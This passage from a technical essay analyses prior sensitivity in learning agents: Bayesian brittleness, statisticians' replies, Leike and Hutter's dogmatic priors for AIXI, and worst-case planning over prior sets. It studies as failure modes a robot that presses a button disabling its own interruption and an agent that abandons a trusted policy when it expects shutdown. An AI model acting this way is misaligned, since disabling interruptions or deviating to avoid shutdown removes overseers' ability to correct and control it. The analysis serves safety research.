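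The bound on average loss, calculated before the data arrive, still holds. If prior B is right, a robot with prior A loses 67 points when the lamp lights. This happens in 2 runs out of 1,000, so the average loss is 0.13 points, below the bound of $2Re = 0.28$. In general, a prior change of $e$ moves the posterior by at most $2e$ on average over the data the agent expects to see. At $e = 0.001$, the chance of seeing data that move the posterior by 0.1 or more is therefore at most 2%. But that chance is calculated under the agent's own prior. If missing rails are common in the real warehouse, the robot will often be in the case to which its prior gave a low probability.

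A limit on the ratio between two priors gives a stronger guarantee, as it did for rare events under a learned imitation. If no environment's weight changes by more than a factor of $M$ in either direction, the odds between any two hypotheses change by at most a factor of $M^2$, whatever the data. At $M = 1.1$, a posterior probability of 50% can rise to at most 55%. Prior A doesn't satisfy any such limit because it gives the missing rail zero weight.

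### Bayesian brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give an example where small errors do little harm. A bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the others are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair coin is 91%. Assuming 100 coins instead of 102, or fair coins that are slightly unbalanced, barely changes this probability. Each record of ten flips has a reasonably large probability, so conditioning on it does not magnify a small error much.

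Outcomes on a continuous scale are different. In the main example, a statistician wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. The candidate distributions depend on a parameter $\theta$ with a uniform prior, and a $\theta$ near 1 puts most of the probability near 1. After one observation at 0.5, the estimate under the first model is 0.5.

The second model matches the first except in a very narrow interval around 0.5, where every candidate with $\theta$ below 0.999 assigns a billionth of the density it did in the first model. The observation falls in this interval, so it all but rules out those candidates, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. Lowering the density for candidates with $\theta$ above 0.001 instead would bring the estimate close to 0. Narrowing the interval makes the two models arbitrarily close in total variation, but the estimates stay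 far apart as long as the measurement is precise enough to place the observation inside the interval.

The bound $e/b$ accounts for this if $e$ measures the change in the joint distribution of parameter and data, because the same derivation applies to that distribution. Narrowing the gap shrinks $e$, but the probability $b$ of an observation measured that precisely shrinks in the same proportion, so the bound stays the same.

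Owhadi and colleagues prove a general version for any number of observations. Under a weak condition that most standard models satisfy, for any total variation distance, however small, if the measurements are precise enough, some model within that distance gives an estimate as low as any value possible under the original prior, and another gives one as high. These results do not contradict Kara and Yüksel's, because a bound on average loss weights each observation by its probability, whereas the brittleness theorem concerns the nearby model that does worst on a fixed observation.

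How precise the measurements must be depends on how much the designer has specified. In another example, the prior fixes the joint distribution of the first $k$ moments of the unknown distribution (its average, its average square and so on) and leaves the rest open. Before the data, the estimate of the average is 0.5. After one observation with precision $\delta$, the highest possible estimate is at least

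$$1 - 4\mathrm{e}\left(\frac{2k\delta}{\mathrm{e}}\right)^{\frac{1}{2k+1}},$$

where $\mathrm{e}$ is the base of natural logarithms. With one moment, this reaches 0.9 at a precision of about one in a million. With ten moments, it takes a precision of about $10^{-44}$, which no instrument has. Owhadi and colleagues accordingly suggest that inference from limited information may be safer with coarse models. Rounding the data also helps, because it makes $b$ larger.

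Limiting how much the candidates can disagree about the data helps only to the extent that it limits how much the agent can learn. Suppose every candidate must agree with a reference distribution about the probability of the data to within a factor of $\alpha$, and that a probability of interest can be at most 0.5 before the data. The highest possible posterior value is then $1/(1+\alpha^{-2})$. This is 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$, where the data cannot change the agent's beliefs, 0.8 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.99 at $\alpha = 10$. If the limit applies to each observation separately, the factors multiply. With a tolerance of 10% per observation, the posterior can reach 0.87 after ten observations and 0.9999 after fifty.

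### How statisticians replied

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics behind the brittleness claim but reject its conclusion. Their example has four observations, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, and an ordinary analysis gives an average of 0.26. To push the estimate close to 1, the altered model must have notches in its probability density at exactly those four points for every parameter value except the highest. Under those highest values, the chance of four observations this low is about $10^{-38}$. No one could specify the notches before seeing the data, and they would not be believable afterwards.

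*Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews* discusses a companion paper by Owhadi and Scovel. Evans, the reviewer, argues that real measurements have finite precision, so a paradox that disappears when everything is finite reflects an overly general model. If the set of allowed priors is large enough, the estimate can take any value, but we learn little from this about Bayesian inference. Evans adds that estimates depend heavily on the prior when the data conflict with it, that is, when the truth lies in a region to which the prior gave low probability. Statisticians can test for such a conflict.

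Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data, so this objection would rule out checking conclusions against a set of priors at all. In their longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2018), Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan also reject the weaker objection that these priors depend on the data too much. If the dependence counts as excessive whenever it produces brittleness, the method can never count as brittle. In *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013), a statistician's reflections on the field, Wasserman counts these results among the unanswered challenges to Bayesian inference.

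For a learning agent, Wallstrom and Higdon's reply is a good objection to the notched models, since a designer who fixes the prior in advance cannot tune it to the data. It does not apply to the lamp example, because a designer can give a missing rail a weight of zero through ordinary oversight, without knowing the data. Evans's check would help in that case if the robot treated the lit lamp as a surprise and asked for help, but a robot that expects harmless faults once in 1,000 runs might not detect a conflict.

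Errors can also enter after learning has begun, because most agents can only approximate their posterior and use the result as the prior for the next observation. Owhadi and colleagues warn that a total variation bound on such errors does not guarantee stability. An error of 0.001 can grow to 0.1 after an observation that had a 1% chance, and a second such observation can raise it to the maximum.

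With enough data, a tiny difference between priors can change which action an agent chooses. Suppose interruptions occur in 1% of runs, so the direct route is worth 40.6 and is the better choice. One robot's prior allows only rates of 10% and 20%. Another robot's prior also gives the 1% rate a probability of one in a million. Both study records of other robots' direct runs. The first robot settles on 10%, the nearest rate it allows, and presses the button. For the second robot, the odds of the true rate are about even after 200 records and typically above a million to one after 400, so it doesn't press the button. Giving some weight to every possibility protects an agent only if it sees the relevant data. A robot that learned only from its own runs would press the button on its first run, which would switch off the interruption, so it would never see how rare interruptions are.

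### A prior that experience cannot correct

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the choice of prior can dictate the behaviour of AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment. For any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, they construct a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than some small amount $\varepsilon$, where the best possible value is 1.

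The construction starts from a mixture $\xi$ of all computable environments. It adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior gives $\nu$ a weight of $1/2$ and $\xi$ a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, so $\nu$'s share of the total is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ has the same value in both environments, and that value is greater than $\varepsilon$. Deviating has a value of 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its average value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$ and therefore less than the value of following $\pi$.

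More experience never changes this, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions while the agent follows $\pi$. No observation it makes along the way can be evidence for one over the other. The agent could learn that the punishment does not exist only by deviating from $\pi$.

The same calculation gives the weight that any such prior needs. Let $h$ be the share of the punishing environment, $v$ the value of following $\pi$, and $u$ the best value that the agent expects from deviating if there is no punishment. The agent keeps to $\pi$ when $v > (1-h)u$, that is, when

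$$h > 1 - \frac{v}{u}.$$

| Value of following the policy | Value of deviating without punishment | Weight on punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 2.4% |
| 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.12% |

A small weight can therefore lose the agent only a little reward, by its own estimate. A prior can hold AIXI to a policy that earns almost nothing only if it gives nearly all its weight to the punishing environment. Such a prior is not a small perturbation of an ordinary one, so the theorem is consistent with the bound $Re$. But nobody knows which prior is the ordinary one. Universal priors favour short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. For pure prediction, changing the language adds only a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because an unlucky choice of language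 can make the punishing environment's program the short one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture, by giving each environment a heavily weighted copy that punishes deviation.

A designer might use a dogmatic prior for safety by choosing a trusted policy as $\pi$, so that the agent expects disaster if it deviates. Ebtekar and Cohen's golden handcuffs agent calls a mentor because of a similar expectation. But the prior constrains the agent less when the trusted policy's prospects get worse. With $h = 0.5$ and $u = 1$, the agent deviates once it expects less than 0.5 from the trusted policy, for example because people are about to shut the agent down.

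The remedies all make the agent try things. Leike and Hutter mention adding exploration or optimism. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, which is how Kosoy's delegative agent picks the hypothesis it acts on. A Thompson sampling agent that gives punishment a 10% weight draws an environment without punishment nine times out of ten, and soon finds out whether the punishment is real. If it is, the agent has entered a trap.

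A commenter on the LessWrong post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* proposed a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it produce various outputs. Receiving any reward after a forced deviation would rule out the punishing environment. This moves the risk to the operator, who has to know which deviations are safe. It also does not rule out environments where the punishment begins only after the learning phase ends, and a universal prior gives some weight to those.

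### Planning for the worst prior in a set

A designer who cannot justify a single prior can give the agent a set $\mathcal{C}$ of them. The agent then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable prior in the set:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{w\in\mathcal{C}} V_w^\pi.$$

In Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, for example "the lamp works, and anything may light it". Kosoy's delegative agent, the pessimistic imitator and the golden handcuffs all require the true environment or demonstrator to be among the agent's hypotheses. In infra-Bayesianism, the true environment only has to fit one of the partial descriptions.

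If the set of priors contains the right one, the agent's expected value is at least the worst-case value it planned for, even if the designer's best guess is wrong. In the lamp example, suppose the set contains every prior that gives a missing rail a weight between 0 and 0.001, taken from the weight on "all is normal". After the lamp lights, the probability of a missing rail is between 0 and 50%, depending on the prior. The agent plans for 50% and takes the detour, whichever prior in the set the designer would have picked. If the rail is never missing, the detour loses 4 points in one run out of 1,000.

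The robot's action is now sensitive to where the edge of the set lies. If the largest allowed weight on a missing rail is 28 in a million, the robot drives past the dock, and at 30 in a million it takes the detour. Moving the edge by $e$ changes the best worst-case value by at most $Re$ before any data, just as for a single prior, but the chosen action can still jump. Setting the edge too wide loses 4 points when the lamp lights, while setting it too narrow can lose 138, so a designer in doubt has a reason to widen it.

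Observations also affect a set of priors in ways they do not affect a single prior. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 12 points on heads and loses 10 on tails, for an average gain of 1. The agent knows nothing about the bias of a second coin, and a referee reports only whether the two coins match. If they match, the chance that the first coin shows heads equals the second coin's chance of heads. If they differ, it equals the second coin's chance of tails. Either could be 0, so an agent that recomputes the worst case after the report refuses the bet either way and earns nothing. Always taking the bet would earn 1 point on average for every possible bias of the second coin.

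With Kosoy and Appel's update rule, the agent still prefers the plan it made at the start after it sees an observation. The rule does this by recording, along with each distribution, what the plan would have earned if the observation had gone the other way. Keeping that record and finding the worst prior for each policy add to the computation needed for planning.

The main drawback of planning for the worst case over a set of models is that the agent can become too cautious. If the set contains every model close to the designer's own in total variation, Owhadi and colleagues' theorem implies that, after precise enough measurements, the worst case can be the worst outcome that the prior allows. Every action may then look equally bad, and the agent has no basis for choosing.

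A worst-case agent is also more easily trapped by a dogmatic prior than a Bayesian one. Suppose following the familiar policy earns 0.80 and deviating would earn 0.82 if it goes unpunished. The agent's set of priors contains one that gives punishment no weight and another that gives it 3%. A Bayesian agent with equal credence in the two priors puts 1.5% on punishment and deviates, since deviating is worth $0.985 \times 0.82$, or about 0.81. The worst-case agent plans for 3%, values deviating at about 0.795 and keeps to the familiar policy. To prevent this, the designer has to leave such priors out of the set, which requires knowing that the punishment is imaginary.
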